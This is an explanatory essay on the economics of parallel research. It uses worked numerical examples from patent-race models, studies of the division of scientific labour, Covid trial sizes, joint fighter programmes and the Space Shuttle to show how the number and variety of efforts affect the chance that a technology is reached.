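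The best result improves more with extra attempts when results are more unequal. If quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten attempts averages 123 and the best of a hundred averages 138. Profits from inventions are far more unequal than that. In the samples Scherer cites, the top tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits. In a distribution where a typical attempt is worth $1,000 and a few are worth hundreds of thousands, the best of ten is typically worth about $32,000 and the best of a hundred about $290,000.

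Scherer used that lopsided distribution to fill imaginary dartboards with 100 payoffs each, then simulated throwing darts at random. The player collected every payoff hit, not just the largest, but hitting the same one twice earned nothing extra. At $4,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim would throw 29 darts on average, one at each payoff worth more than the throw, while a player throwing at random did best with at least 100 darts.

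The exact numbers from this experiment are unreliable because a few huge payoffs dominate the results. The average payoff was $7,032, so random throws costing $8,000 should lose money, yet sets of 20 such throws made an average profit of $80,650. Scherer acknowledged that those sets had been lucky. Based on the average payoff and the chance of hitting something new, the best number of throws at $4,000 each is about 57. That is still twice what someone with perfect aim would need, so the experiment still supports the broader conclusion that a funder who can't tell in advance which projects will be valuable should run more of them, provided the average project earns back its cost.

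### Splitting a fixed budget

In all these models, an extra approach costs extra money. A funder with a fixed budget has to take that money from the approaches it already supports, and an approach with too little money may achieve nothing.

Suppose a funder has $120 million. Each approach needs $20 million for a laboratory and equipment before the first attempt, and each attempt costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success. In the third column of the table, all attempts are assumed to be independent. In the last column, as in the ten-group example, half of all approaches are assumed to be unworkable, and an attempt at a workable one has a 40% chance of success.

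| Approaches funded | Attempts in each | Chance if attempts are independent | Chance if an approach may be unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 83% | 68% |
| 3 | 2 | 74% | 69% |
| 4 | 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the attempts are independent, splitting the money among more approaches lowers the chance of success, because a second laboratory uses money that could have paid for two more attempts. If a whole approach can turn out to be unworkable, two or three approaches are much better than one. In both cases, funding five approaches leaves each group with a laboratory and $4 million, which is too little for a single attempt, so no group can make one.

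A clinical trial needs a minimum number of patients to be useful, and many trials early in the Covid-19 pandemic planned for too few. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 689 trials by 9 April 2020 with a combined target of 396,366 participants, but half of them aimed for about 120 people or fewer. Hydroxychloroquine was the subject of 110 trials. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, a trial needs 906 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter cut in deaths when a fifth of untreated patients die. The median planned group had 134 patients. *Adjunctive treatment in COVID-19 and sepsis* reports that RECOVERY, a trial that did reach a useful size, enrolled almost 8,200 patients and showed that the drug baricitinib reduced deaths from 14% to 12%.

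Dividing those 1,812 patients among seven trials would leave each with about an 18% chance of detecting the effect. The chance that at least one of the seven detects it is 76%, close to the single trial's 80%. But if the drug is useless, seven trials would produce at least one false success about 16% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one trial, so doctors should not trust a lone positive result. If the drug works, the chance of two or more positive results is only 38%.

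Fretheim (2021), in *COVID-19*, defends small trials, arguing that reviewers can combine them later and that for many public health measures the alternative is no trial at all. Pooling the seven trials does recover nearly all the statistical power of the large one, but only if they measure the same things. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* found too few that measured plain outcomes such as death or length of hospital stay. Machines are harder to pool than data, so splitting the money for one robot hand among seven groups leaves them without a working hand.

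The limited evidence on what firms do suggests that they more often fund too few approaches than too many. *Structuring the NP Pipeline* (2012) calculated the best number of projects at each stage from their cost, chance of survival and expected profit, and compared it with real drug development. In the cases it covered, firms tended to run fewer projects than the calculated best number. This finding depends on how accurate the model's estimates of profit and survival are.

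ESMT Berlin's *Have you placed your bets on the winners?* describes Ronald Klingebiel and Christian Rammer's study of more than 1,400 firms. Firms that spread their budgets over many projects had more successful innovations, even when each project got little money. Successful firms readily cancelled failing projects. Cancelling projects helps to explain how thin funding can work even though projects need a minimum scale to succeed. A firm can start many projects cheaply, then give the remaining ones enough to finish. However, the study compares different firms, so those with broad portfolios may have had better ideas or managers. It also counts successes of any kind, and a firm can have many without reaching the technology a particular funder wants.

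## How researchers spread over approaches when nobody assigns them

For most technologies, no single funder decides how many groups work on them or which approaches those groups take. Firms enter a field when they expect to profit, and scientists choose projects partly for the grants, prizes and reputation they might earn. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* notes that these incentives coordinate research somewhat even though nobody plans it. Economists and philosophers have built models to compare the result with what a good planner would choose.

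### How hard rivals try

A *race* is a contest in which arriving first is worth more than arriving later. In a patent race, the first firm takes the whole prize. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a patent race between n identical firms. Each firm makes a single payment, x, at the start. This gives it a hazard rate of success, h(x), that is constant over time and higher for larger payments. The firms work independently, so the expected wait until the first success is 1/(n × h(x)).

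Suppose the prize is worth V on the day a firm wins it, the firm's rivals have a combined hazard rate of a, and money loses value at a rate r for each year of waiting. The firm's expected profit is

V × h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x.

Another rival increases *a* and makes the firm less likely to win. Once there are at least two firms, each therefore spends less as more join. Loury showed that the expected date of reaching the technology still gets earlier, because the newcomers add more than the other firms cut.

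Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption. Their firms keep paying x every year until somebody succeeds, so the expected profit, apart from any fixed cost, is

(V × h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r).

With this change, each firm spends more as rivals join. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, quote the economist Jennifer Reinganum's explanation. In Loury's model, another rival reduces what a firm can expect to win but not its costs. In Lee and Wilde's, another rival also reduces the firm's expected costs, because the race ends sooner and the firm can stop paying.

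The table gives an example with a prize of $100 million and r = 5%. Spending $1 million produces a hazard rate of 3% a year, and spending four times as much doubles it.

| Firms | Single payment by each firm | Expected wait | Yearly payment by each firm | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.0m | 4.8 years | $1.5m | 13.5 years |
| 5 | $7.3m | 2.5 years | $1.9m | 4.9 years |
| 10 | $4.2m | 1.6 years | $2.0m | 2.3 years |

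The two halves of the table are not comparable, because a single payment here buys a hazard rate that lasts forever. Real efforts have both kinds of cost. Most of the cost of a laboratory comes at the start, while salaries continue until the work ends. A new competitor brings the expected date forward whichever cost dominates, but whether it makes the existing firms try harder depends on which one does.

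### Whether too many firms join

In both models, each firm spends more than is best for society. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains why in a more general model of patent races: a firm values the whole prize, while a planner values only how much sooner the discovery comes than it would have come from the firm's rivals.

The waste can be large. With ten firms making single payments, the race in the table costs $42 million in total and takes 1.6 years on average. If the prize equals the benefit to society, a planner would have each firm spend about $0.7 million and wait four years on average. After costs, the planner's version is worth $76 million, compared with $50 million for the race.

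Loury also found that too many firms enter if the first money spent on research achieves little, as when a firm has to build a laboratory before it can try anything. In the earlier example, each approach costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success, and success is worth $10 million. A funder paying for everything would stop at four approaches. If anyone may enter and one of the successful firms, chosen by luck, takes the whole prize, eight firms enter, because each can then expect $1.04 million, slightly more than its cost. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 59% to 83%, but the total expected gain after costs falls from $1.9 million to $0.3 million. Pankaj Tandon's 1983 paper *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* examines this kind of duplication.

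This calculation assumes that the winner collects everything the technology is worth. If success is worth $100 million to society and the winner keeps only $10 million, eight firms still enter, but the best number for society is now fourteen. Competition can therefore produce too many efforts or too few, depending on how much of the benefit the winner can keep. The theoretical case that it produces too many is weaker for technologies whose benefits go mostly to the public.

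Someone who cares only about whether and when the technology is reached should welcome even the wasteful entrants, unless speed is itself dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models such a case, in which the firms' progress creates a risk of disaster that they all share.

### When another competitor makes no difference

Adding firms doesn't always increase total research spending. Delbono and Lambertini simulated a version of Lee and Wilde's race in which the firms already sell the same product and compete to find a cheaper way of making it, so each additional firm also reduces the others' profits from selling the product. When research was unproductive, total spending fell as the number of firms rose above one. When research was productive, total spending kept rising with the number of firms if the possible saving was large, but rose and then fell if it was small.

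The constant hazard rate is another weak point because it leaves out experience. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the theory, Gilbert (2006) warns that results from such "memory-less" races do not hold for other plausible kinds of research. If a firm is certain to succeed once it has accumulated enough experience, a firm that has fallen far behind does best to give up, and new firms that start far behind don't change the leader's pace.

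Uncertainty makes giving up less attractive. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes, the firm with less experience sometimes spent more than the leader to catch up, while the leader relied on what it already knew. A tenth competitor may therefore matter a lot in a young field where success depends heavily on luck, but may hardly matter in a field where a leader has years of relevant experience.

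### Why rivals choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, concluded that two firms in the same research race would choose approaches more similar than is best for society.

Suppose two firms compete for a $100 million prize, equal to the technology's value to society. The standard approach has a 30% chance of working, and an unusual one has an independent 15% chance. If the firms use the same approach, they succeed or fail together, and they split the prize if they succeed. For now, both approaches cost the same.

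If both firms choose the standard approach, the chance that the technology is reached is 30% and each firm can expect $15 million. If one of them switched, the chance would rise to 40.5%, but that firm could expect only $12.75 million, so neither switches. Its rival's expected prize would rise to $27.75 million, because the rival would more often be the only winner.

Rivals have some reason to choose different approaches, since a sole winner earns more than one that has to share. In this example, a firm would switch to the unusual approach by itself if that approach worked more than about 17.6% of the time, although society would gain from the switch if the approach had any chance of working. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that the bias towards similar projects holds under fairly general conditions, both for projects that either succeed or fail and for projects whose results vary in quality.

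They started from the many recorded cases of *simultaneous discovery*, in which two or more groups independently reach the same result at about the same time. A planner who runs parallel projects will sometimes get the same answer twice, so these cases show that research is too uniform only if they happen too often. The proof assumes there are only two firms, and it does not measure how large the bias is in practice.

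The same model predicts that firms take too many risks. Suppose each of two projects will produce a result whose quality is equally likely to be anything between 4 and 5, and only the better result gets used. If one firm switches to a project that could produce anything from 3 to 6 with equal likelihood, the expected quality of the better result rises from 4.67 to 4.89, a gain of 0.22. The firm's own expected reward rises by 0.28, because part of its gain comes at its rival's expense. It would therefore pay slightly more for the gamble than it is worth to society. However, this excessive risk-taking may improve the chance of reaching a demanding standard. The risky project has a one-in-six chance of reaching a quality of at least 5.5, which is beyond the safe project's range.

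Rivals can also crowd onto the same problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that competition puts too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and solves them too early. Suppose ten firms can each work on one problem worth $100 million or on any of many others worth $20 million, and one firm is enough to solve each problem. Five firms will pursue the large problem, since each can then expect $20 million there, the same as elsewhere. The ten firms produce $200 million in total, the same as if the large problem did not exist. If one firm worked on it and the other nine each worked on a different smaller problem, they would produce $280 million.

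### Why work on future alternatives pays too little

Dasgupta and Maskin's rivals choose between approaches that could all be useful today. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu considers technologies that will become useful only later. For most of the twentieth century, almost all research on cars went into petrol vehicles, although many people expected other energy sources to eventually have a large market. Acemoglu explains how patents could produce this pattern even if everyone is well informed.

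A patent stops others from copying an invention, but it usually doesn't entitle the inventor to payments from those who improve on it substantially. Someone who improves a petrol engine can sell it until a better one appears. But if an inventor improves an electric car before there is a market, nobody will buy it, and by the time buyers want electric cars, another inventor has probably made a better one. Society benefits from both improvements because later inventors build on them, but only the petrol engine's inventor gets paid.

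Acemoglu illustrates this with a scientist who divides a year between a technology on sale now and an alternative that may replace it in the next period. Suppose the chance of replacement is 90%, an improvement adds 20% to quality, and the chance of making one rises with the square root of the time spent. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else improves on the scientist's invention before the next period's sales, a scientist who wants to earn the most spends 16% of the year on the alternative, while a planner would want 44%. If the chance of somebody else improving on it is 90%, the scientist spends less than 1%, and the planner would want 47%. Faster progress by others therefore makes early work on the alternative more valuable to society but less rewarding for the person who does it.

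In Acemoglu's longer model, many scientists choose between current technologies and their likely successors. Let s be the yearly rate at which successors replace current technologies, g the rate at which other inventors improve current ones, and r the discount rate. The expected reward for working on a successor, as a fraction of the reward for working on the current technology, is at most

s / (r + s + g).

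This fraction is always below 1, so there is an equilibrium in which nobody works on successors. If s and r are each 5% a year and g is 20%, the fraction is 17%. When technologies are replaced often enough, this equilibrium is worse for growth than having some scientists work on successors.

Patents that paid for every later use would remove the problem but would be hard to run, because, as Acemoglu remarks, everyone who invented something with a laser would owe money to Einstein and other physicists. He suggests variety among researchers as a remedy. Some are much better at the neglected kind of work, some are more optimistic about its prospects, and some enjoy it enough to accept less money. With a fraction of 17%, a scientist more than six times as productive on the successor would choose it for profit alone.

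Such differences would only partly correct the shortage. Acemoglu also cautions that, in the example of cars, a wider search that would have paid off in hindsight was not necessarily the better bet at the time. Determining whether research has actually become too narrow requires records of what people worked on, which the model does not provide.

### When self-interest divides the work

Philosophers of science asked how a scientific community could explore more than one theory if all its members were reasonable, had the same evidence, and therefore agreed on which theory was most likely to be right. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, suggested that ambition could help, because a scientist who wants credit may prefer a less likely theory that fewer others are working on.

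Suppose twenty scientists are looking for the structure of a molecule, and exactly one of two theories is right. One has a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. Each scientist working with the right theory has a 20% chance of finding the structure, and one of those who find it gets the prize.

| On the likelier theory | On the other theory | How they chose | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
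| 20 | 0 | Everyone backs the likelier theory | 69% |
| 16 | 4 | Each maximises the chance of the prize | 86% |
| 12 | 8 | A planner assigns them | 90% |

If all twenty scientists work on the likelier theory, each has a 3.5% chance of the prize. A scientist who moved to the other theory would have a 6% chance, so scientists move until nobody can gain by moving, which leaves sixteen on the likelier theory and four on the other. The ambitious scientists do much better as a group than those who follow the evidence, although they still leave too few on the less likely theory.

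The benefit depends on the numbers chosen, because ambition spreads scientists out only once enough of them are working on the likelier theory. With ten scientists instead of twenty, each has a 6.2% chance of the prize if all back that theory, and one who switched would have a 6% chance. Nobody switches, so the group has a 62% chance of success, while a planner who split them seven and three would achieve 70%.

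The benefit also depends on what the scientists believe. If all twenty overestimate the likelier theory's probability by slightly more than ten percentage points, putting it above about 80%, none of them switches to the other theory. The chance of success then falls back to 69%, and the whole benefit is lost.

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon similarly criticised models of this kind in general for assuming that scientists know what everyone else is working on and how each project's chances depend on the number of people in it. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, which summarises their work, slightly weakening two key assumptions leads to qualitatively different behaviour. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) adds that institutions inside and outside science also determine whether a community divides its work well, so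 the community can't rely on an invisible hand alone.

### Paying only the first discoverer

Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends this priority rule as a way of directing researchers to where they are most useful, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

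Suppose a leading approach has an 80% chance of success and a second one has an independent 30% chance. One more researcher would add 2 percentage points to the leading approach's chance or 5 points to the second's. An added success on one approach matters only if the other fails, so the overall chance rises by 1.4 points if the researcher joins the leading approach and by 1 point if they join the second. A system that paid for every success would draw the researcher to the second approach. If only the first discoverer gets paid, and the leading approach would always finish first when both work, the researcher does better by joining the leading approach, which is also the better choice for society.

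The example depends on the assumption about which approach finishes first. If the second approach would finish first in more than about 22% of the cases where both work, the priority rule attracts the researcher to it as well.

Strevens praises the winner-takes-all reward, known as the priority rule, while Dasgupta and Maskin blame it for making research approaches too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin compare it with an ideal planner, whereas Strevens asks how well it works as a reward scheme that a society could use. The rule could be better than rewarding every success and still leave rivals' approaches too similar.

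Romero (2017) raises a more practical objection in *Novelty vs. Replicability*. Strevens assumes that a first discovery is settled, so repeating it would be a waste. But many published findings fail to replicate, and the priority rule gives scientists little reason to check them. This may matter less for a machine, because buyers find out whether it works. It matters more for the published results that engineers use to choose an approach, because one unchecked mistake can mislead several groups.

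### Keeping a second approach alive

Kitcher's scientists know the odds from the start, but real researchers have to learn them from results, and early results can mislead. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this process in papers from 2007 and 2010. Each simulated researcher chooses between a familiar method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. They use whichever has looked better so far, and learn from their own results and those of colleagues they communicate with. The new method produces evidence only while somebody is using it, so a run of bad luck can lead everyone to abandon it without ever learning that it is better.

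Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner, but they settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each researcher heard from only a few others. Stubbornness had a similar effect to limited communication, because researchers with strong initial opinions kept using the new method after others had given up. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they went on disagreeing and never settled on the better method. Zollman concluded that a variety of methods is useful if it lasts long enough for good evidence to arrive and then ends.

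Communication can hurt by making it more likely that every laboratory drops a better method. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one. Three laboratories each try the new method five times and drop it if fewer than half of the attempts they know about succeed. If they share their results, all three drop it with probability 21%. If they don't, each drops it with probability 32%, but all three do so with probability only 3%. Isolation also has a drawback, since at least one laboratory wrongly drops the better method 68% of the time.

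If the new method worked 90% of the time, the three laboratories would almost never all drop it, whether or not they shared results, so isolation would only slow them down. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found the same pattern. Less communication helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, because the group was small, each researcher collected little data, or the two methods were almost equally good. Research on a new technology is often hard in this way, because few groups work on it and tests are expensive, but the result doesn't justify secrecy in general.

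Attempts to show that researchers should seek out untried approaches have run into similar problems. Weisberg and Muldoon imagined research as exploring an unknown landscape, where each point is an approach and its height is the value of what researchers would learn from it. In their 2009 simulations, explorers who avoided points that others had visited did very well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, replied that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy and that the simulations had not established a benefit from dividing the work. Novelty is valuable when the untried approaches are reasonably promising, and in a simulation that depends on the landscape the programmer chose.

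### Too many efforts on too few approaches

Together, the models imply that a field can have too many efforts and too few approaches at the same time. In the two-firm example, both firms choose the standard approach. If each attempt costs $10 million, society pays $20 million for a 30% chance of something worth $100 million, an expected net gain of $10 million. One firm alone would have the same 30% chance, and the expected net gain would be $20 million. Two firms on different approaches would have a 40.5% chance and an expected net gain of $20.5 million, so the second firm is worth slightly more than it costs, but only if it takes the unusual approach.

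If a third firm can enter, it chooses the unusual approach, where it can expect $12 million, because it would only break even on the standard one. A fourth firm stays out. The chance of success then reaches 40.5%, but two firms could have achieved the same. Similarly, in Kitcher's example, nobody leaves the likelier theory when there are ten scientists, but four do when there are twenty. A crowded field therefore probably covers more approaches than a sparse one, though fewer than the same people could cover if somebody assigned them.

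However, crowding makes Acemoglu's problem worse. If doubling the number of scientists doubles the rate at which current technologies improve, from 20% to 40% a year, the relative reward for working on a successor falls from 17% to 10%. Adding competitors will not lead to work on a technology that nobody can sell yet, so somebody has to pay for that work directly or find researchers who would do it anyway.

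## How several motives keep a technology in development

A technology that nobody can sell yet may still get funding from someone who wants it for another reason, such as an army, or a government concerned with national prestige. An extra motive can bring in money for additional efforts, keep work going when another motive lapses, increase the total reward for success, and lead developers to favour a different design.

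An extra motive adds a research effort only if it brings new money that funds a new team. If an army and a hospital chain each fund their own team, there are two efforts. If both order from the same firm, there is still only one effort, although that firm now has more to gain.

A larger reward justifies trying more approaches. In the earlier example of approaches that cost $1 million and work 20% of the time, a funder who values success at $10 million should pay for four. If a second buyer values success just as highly, the two together should pay for seven, which raises the chance of success from 59% to 79%. A second motive can also justify a first approach when one motive alone would not. If two buyers each value success at $3 million, neither would fund a $1 million approach alone, because each could expect only $600,000 back. Together they could expect $1.2 million, but they may still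 not fund it if each hopes the other will pay.

Organisations with different motives also need different things from a machine. *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the US Congress told the Air Force and the Navy in the 1970s to buy versions of the same fighter. The Air Force chose one of two prototypes, which became the F-16. The Navy argued that neither met its needs and developed the losing prototype into the F/A-18, which had nothing in common with the F-16.

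Efforts with different designs are less likely to fail for the same reason. When the Soviet-designed MiG-15 appeared in the Korean War and outclassed the American fighters, the US Air Force quickly upgraded the F-86, one of its four jet fighters. RAND points out that if the Air Force had relied on a single type of fighter other than the F-86, it might not have had that option.

No motive makes an unworkable approach work, although a new one may lead somebody to try a different approach.

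### When one motive lapses

Suppose each motive has a 50% chance of lapsing within a decade, and work continues as long as at least one remains. With one motive, work has a 50% chance of continuing through the decade. With four independent motives, that chance rises to about 94%, because the probability that all four lapse is 0.5^4, or about 6%.

Motives can also lapse together, because a recession or a fatal accident may discourage every funder at once. Suppose a common shock with probability 0.2 ends all four motives. For each motive still to lapse with probability 0.5 overall, it must lapse with probability 0.375 when there is no shock, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. All four then lapse with probability

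0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^4 = 0.216,

and the chance that work continues falls from 94% to 78%.

| Motives | Work continues if motives are independent | Work continues if a common shock is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% |
| 4 | 94% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real technology.

Having several motives can keep an effort funded for longer, which gives it more time to succeed. Suppose any one motive is enough to keep an effort funded, each motive independently has a 50% chance of lapsing per decade, at a steady rate, and the effort has a 5% hazard rate of success per year while it is funded. A single motive lasts 14 years on average and gives a 42% chance of reaching the technology. With four motives, the last one lapses after 30 years on average, and the chance rises to 71%. Four motives only about double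 the time available because they all run at the same time. If there is also a 50% chance that the approach is unworkable, the chances of success fall to 21% with one motive and 35% with four.

Extra motives matter more for slower technologies. If a technology needs 30 unbroken years of work, a single motive has a 12.5% chance of lasting that long. With four motives, the chance that at least one lasts is 41%.

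Work on a technology can also outlast the motive that started it. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that many scientists on the Manhattan Project had justified joining it by citing the danger that Nazi Germany would get the atomic bomb first. They kept working on the project after Germany's defeat.

### Technologies that many industries use

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, modelled how different uses of a technology reinforce one another. A general purpose technology, such as the electric motor, performs one basic function for many industries, keeps improving, and makes those industries' own research more productive. In steam-powered factories, machines had to stand where shafts and belts could reach them. Electric motors let engineers put machines wherever the work required and redesign the whole building, which made better motors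 more valuable.

The model has one maker of a core technology and several industries that build applications on it. A better core technology makes each industry's research more profitable, so each spends more on research. Better applications increase demand for the core technology, so its maker spends more on improving it. More industries adopt the core technology once it is good enough for them, which increases demand again.

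In a simplified version, the core technology helps each industry create $1 billion of value. This value rises in proportion to both the quality of the core technology and the quality of the industry's application. The industry and the core maker split it equally. Improving either technology by a fraction x costs $2x² billion, so a 50% improvement costs $500 million.

| Industries | Who decides on research | Improvement in core technology | Improvement in each application |
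|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each party for itself | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | A planner | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | Each party for itself | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | A planner | 167% | 67% |

With four industries instead of one, the core technology improves about four times as much. Each industry also improves its own application more, even if the other three are unrelated to its business.

Each party still invests too little, because it pays the full cost of its research but receives only part of the benefit. Changing the price of the core technology doesn't solve this. If its maker charges only the cost of production, the industries have the right incentive but the maker earns nothing from its research. Any higher price reduces the industries' reward. Binding contracts to do more research would help, but each industry would rather have the others sign them.

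One demanding buyer can start the process. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest that the US Defense Department may have done this for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, because it was willing to pay well for components far beyond what manufacturers could then make and took on part of the risk. Large private buyers such as IBM also contributed. Such a buyer can pay for early work that the profit-seeking inventors Acemoglu describes would neglect.

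The historical examples are all technologies that succeeded, so they can't show how often technologies with a promising range of uses fail. Electric motors went from under 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 to over 80% by 1930, but that growth doesn't show how much of the motors' improvement came from having many users. The benefits may also come late. In the model of *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a new general purpose technology raises output only after industries have built enough equipment and other inputs to go with it, and productivity may fall at first. Funders who expect quick returns could lose interest before then.

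### Why varied motives make restraint difficult

Varied motives also make it harder to stop a technology deliberately. If four independent motives support the work, removing one lowers the chance that it continues for a decade from 94% to 88%. Removing a second lowers the chance to 75%, and removing a third still leaves it at 50%.

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considers whether some future invention might devastate civilisation unless governments get much better at preventing its misuse. He lists three features of today's world that would make such an invention so dangerous: limited policing, weak global governance and "diverse motivations". Many people and states pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

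Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that the secret would get out even if the US government banned nuclear physics. Some physicists would work it out and tell colleagues to impress them, and spies would pass it to other countries. An opponent of the ban might publish it for what seemed good reasons, which Bostrom calls an example of the unilateralist's curse. Foreign scientists would also discover it independently. Deterring the spies would not stop physicists from telling their colleagues.

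Bostrom expects little from attempts to change people's motives. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5% or 10%, because the remaining half might well be enough to cause it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković is more hopeful, and proposes deradicalisation and a map of future technologies that would identify the dangerous ones in advance.

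The argument that several motives keep a technology in development is strongest for technologies that one person can build or use alone. A technology that needs years of work and a large budget can't continue without major funders, and there are fewer of them to persuade to stop. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and Bostrom partly credits treaties with the fact that only nine states have these weapons. He also accepts that researchers can usefully hold back particular dangerous technologies, such as enriching uranium with lasers, even if stopping technology in general is unrealistic.

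### Several services, one fighter

Extra motives can make a technology harder to build if every funder's requirements go into the same design. The US armed services have often tried to share an aircraft to pay for development once and get lower prices from a longer production run. RAND compared four of these joint programmes with four programmes run for a single service. Nine years after full-scale development began, the estimated cost of developing and buying the aircraft had grown by an average of 65% in the joint programmes and 24% in the others.

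That difference is large enough to cancel the savings from sharing. RAND calculated that two services buying equal numbers of an identical fighter could each save at most 50% of development costs and 13% of production costs. If production costs four times as much as development, the overall saving is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 13% = 20%.

Two separate programmes expected to cost $100 billion together should cost about $80 billion as a joint programme. With average cost growth, the separate programmes would cost $124 billion and the joint one about $131 billion. RAND treated the two totals as roughly equal because the gap in cost growth varied from year to year.

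Eight programmes are a small sample, and the two groups' cost growth overlapped. It ranged from −2% to 48% in the single-service programmes and from 40% to 97% in the joint ones. The joint group included the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, so technical ambition may explain part of the difference. The Air Force commissioned the study and had an interest in its result.

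RAND's explanation is that the services needed different aircraft. The largest joint programme, the F-35, combined an Air Force plan for a light, cheap fighter, a Navy plan for a larger one with two engines, and a Marine Corps plan for one that could land vertically. Its managers wanted the three versions to be 80% common. By July 2008, they shared only about 27% to 43% of their airframes by weight, by the stricter of two official measures.

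When full development of the F-35 began in 2001, its expected lifetime cost was 16% below RAND's estimate for three separate fighters. Nine years later it was 37% or 65% above, depending on the operating costs assumed for the separate fighters. Nobody built those three fighters, so RAND assumed their costs would have grown as fast as the F-22's, another advanced fighter.

These figures concern cost, and the F-35 did reach production. But RAND found no other fully joint fighter programme in the previous 50 years that had done so. The Navy left the joint F-111 programme in the 1960s, four years into development, because its version had become too heavy and expensive and performed poorly. The Navy still wanted a fighter, so it funded a programme of its own, which produced the F-14.

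### The Space Shuttle

Several motives kept the Space Shuttle in development but also made it harder to build. NASA originally wanted it to carry crews and supplies to space stations. After President Nixon rejected the stations, NASA argued that a single reusable vehicle could launch every American satellite more cheaply. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA could justify the investment only by combining commercial, scientific and military cargo, which together would require 50 flights a year. Nixon approved the Shuttle in 1972 for other reasons, including jobs in important states in an election year.

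By 1979 the Space Shuttle programme was late and seemed to be a billion dollars over budget, so President Carter's White House considered whether to continue it. A key reason for continuing was that the United States needed the Shuttle to launch satellites that would verify an arms control treaty. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006) also credits the Air Force with saving the programme when Vice President Mondale and the budget office tried to cut it.

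Military support came with demanding requirements. The Defense Department wanted the Shuttle to carry 40,000 pounds in a 60-foot cargo bay, and sometimes to return to its launch site after a single orbit over the poles. Because the Earth turns during that orbit, the Shuttle had to be able to steer 1,100 miles east on its way down, which required large delta wings and stronger heat protection. The Board concluded that trying to make the Shuttle "all things to all people" created greater risks than more realistic goals would have.

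The Shuttle's first flight slipped from March 1978 to April 1981. It made nine flights in 1985, its busiest year up to then, instead of 50. Each flight cost more than $140 million, seven times the original projection after adjusting for inflation.

Military requirements explain only part of this. A historian quoted by the Board attributed a year of the delay each to budget cuts, the main engines and the heat-resistant tiles, and only the tiles are obviously connected to the military's demands. The budget office's spending limit also led NASA to choose boosters that were cheaper to develop but more expensive to use. It is unclear whether the military needed everything it requested. The Space Review, an online magazine, suggests that it may take decades to learn whether the requirements set in 1970 were logical or wishful.

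Sharing one vehicle also meant that a single accident affected every user. After the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the whole fleet was grounded for more than two and a half years. In June 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Air Force Mangle Missions* reported that the Air Force expected eight payloads a year, while NASA projected only nine to fifteen flights a year for all users once the Shuttle returned. The Air Force and the agency that runs American spy satellites largely went back to single-use rockets. According to the historian John Logsdon, the Shuttle ended up launching almost only NASA's own payloads, and eventually parts of a space station. The programme lost most of its outside customers but continued for the purpose NASA had first proposed.

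### Many motives for one project or for many

Four motives can support one project each or all support the same project. The table compares these cases, assuming, as before, that each motive has a 50% chance of lapsing per decade, independently of the others. The projects also succeed or fail independently, and each of the four separate projects ends when its motive lapses.

| Arrangement | Yearly hazard rate of each project | Chance the technology is reached |
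|---|---|---|
| One motive, one project | 5% | 42% |
| Four motives, one project | 5% | 71% |
| Four motives, one project slowed by conflicting requirements | 3% | 55% |
| Four motives, one project slowed further | 2% | 42% |
| Four motives, four projects | 5% | 89% |

A shared project can therefore slow down a lot before the extra motives stop being worthwhile. In this example, conflicting requirements would have to cut its hazard rate from 5% to about 2% to cancel the benefit of longer support, although success would then come later. RAND's measurements of cost growth don't show how much joint requirements reduce the chance of success.

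Running four projects gives the best result in the table, but it also costs more. If no funder can afford a project alone, combining motives may be the only way to fund one. NASA's economic case for the Shuttle, for example, depended on military cargo.

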